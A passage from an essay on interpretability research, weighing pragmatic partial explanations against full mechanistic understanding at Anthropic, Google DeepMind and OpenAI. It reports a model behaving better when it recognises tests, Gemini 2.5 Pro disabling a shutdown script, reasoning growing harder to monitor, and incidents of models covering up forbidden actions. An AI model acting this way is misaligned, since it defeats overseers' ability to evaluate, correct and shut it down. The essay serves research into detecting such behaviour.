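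Other recent work at Anthropic shows a similar change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at each layer. It uses one fixed linear map per layer, so its size does not depend on how complicated the prompt is. The tradeoff is that it does not describe the full path between the concepts.

If AI agents read the explanations, people have to trust the agents. The commenter on Gao's essay doesn't count this as "full human understanding", because the person would just be delegating to another system. Less trust is needed when a person can check the agent's conclusions by experiment, as Goel and colleagues did when they suppressed the refusal feature. But no single experiment can confirm that a model has no dangerous behaviour, so accepting that conclusion takes more trust. Barez and colleagues treat automated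 interpretability as a separate research programme with its own governance concerns, and propose guardrails for it.

### When partial understanding is enough

Nanda's work on modular addition is still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, and he now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Wiblin reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

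Nanda's team described its alternative in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks a task that stands in for a real safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges an explanation by whether it helps with the task.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The intervention used only this one vector, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken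 the field far more effort, did no better.

In some cases, the team didn't need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team made it clear in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied. The one-sentence explanation that the model was confused about priority was enough to predict this change.

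Google DeepMind concedes a good deal to the pessimists. It describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still far out of reach, for several reasons:

- Models may spread features across several layers.
- Sampling, long conversations and the use of tools make the overall algorithm much more complicated.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away.
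- Models repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which muddies the results of ablation.
- Models built to be interpretable cost too much to train at the frontier.

Only the point about tools and long conversations is directly about size. The others are about how hard it is to find or test an explanation, so they don't show that a full explanation would have to be enormous. The team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment.

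The team also doesn't regard the success of simple models as much of a guide. It considers toy models and even GPT-2 small so far from the frontier that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It would accept such work if it came with a convincing link to a real safety problem.

Gao agrees that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks pursuing it is worth a large bet. Methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future models that are very different from today's. Gao compares using such methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Using a mechanistic explanation would be more like using a debugger, and it might show whether a model is scheming or only appears to be.

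Gao thinks progress can at least be measured, because existing methods are far from the limit of the available tests. Every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Every published circuit size therefore comes from a standard that Gao considers too weak, and sizes will probably rise as the standard gets stricter.

The two sides disagree more about which questions matter most than about the facts. One direction in a model's activations can be enough to make a particular test work again, and for that purpose the size of a full explanation hardly matters. But a partial explanation may not be enough to know that a very capable model has no hidden plan, because it may leave out the part that would reveal one. A reply to the DeepMind post raises a broader worry that research chosen for its foreseeable benefits tends to miss the deepest discoveries,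 since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before Newton developed it.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several practical results from interpretability, including better image classifiers and an improved alternative to the transformer that grew out of the discovery of induction heads. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" therefore looks too harsh. But these results came from understanding a small part of a model, so they support the pragmatic position more than the ambitious one.

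### Priorities at the laboratories in late 2026

Anthropic had also moved away from trying to explain whole models by the end of 2026. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable components and describe how the components interact. He wrote that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

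Part of the reason is that a model's own written reasoning, the easiest explanation of its behaviour to get, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The method that explained Gemini's behaviour in one sentence might fail on newer models. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, where investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A partial explanation could be enough to answer these narrow questions about particular events.

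OpenAI's position is less clear. Gao works there but presents the case for full understanding as a personal opinion that the company's interpretability team doesn't necessarily share. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in the largest models already have one main function, the list of a frontier model's parts would be long, but automated tools could compile it. The unsolved problem would be how the parts combine.
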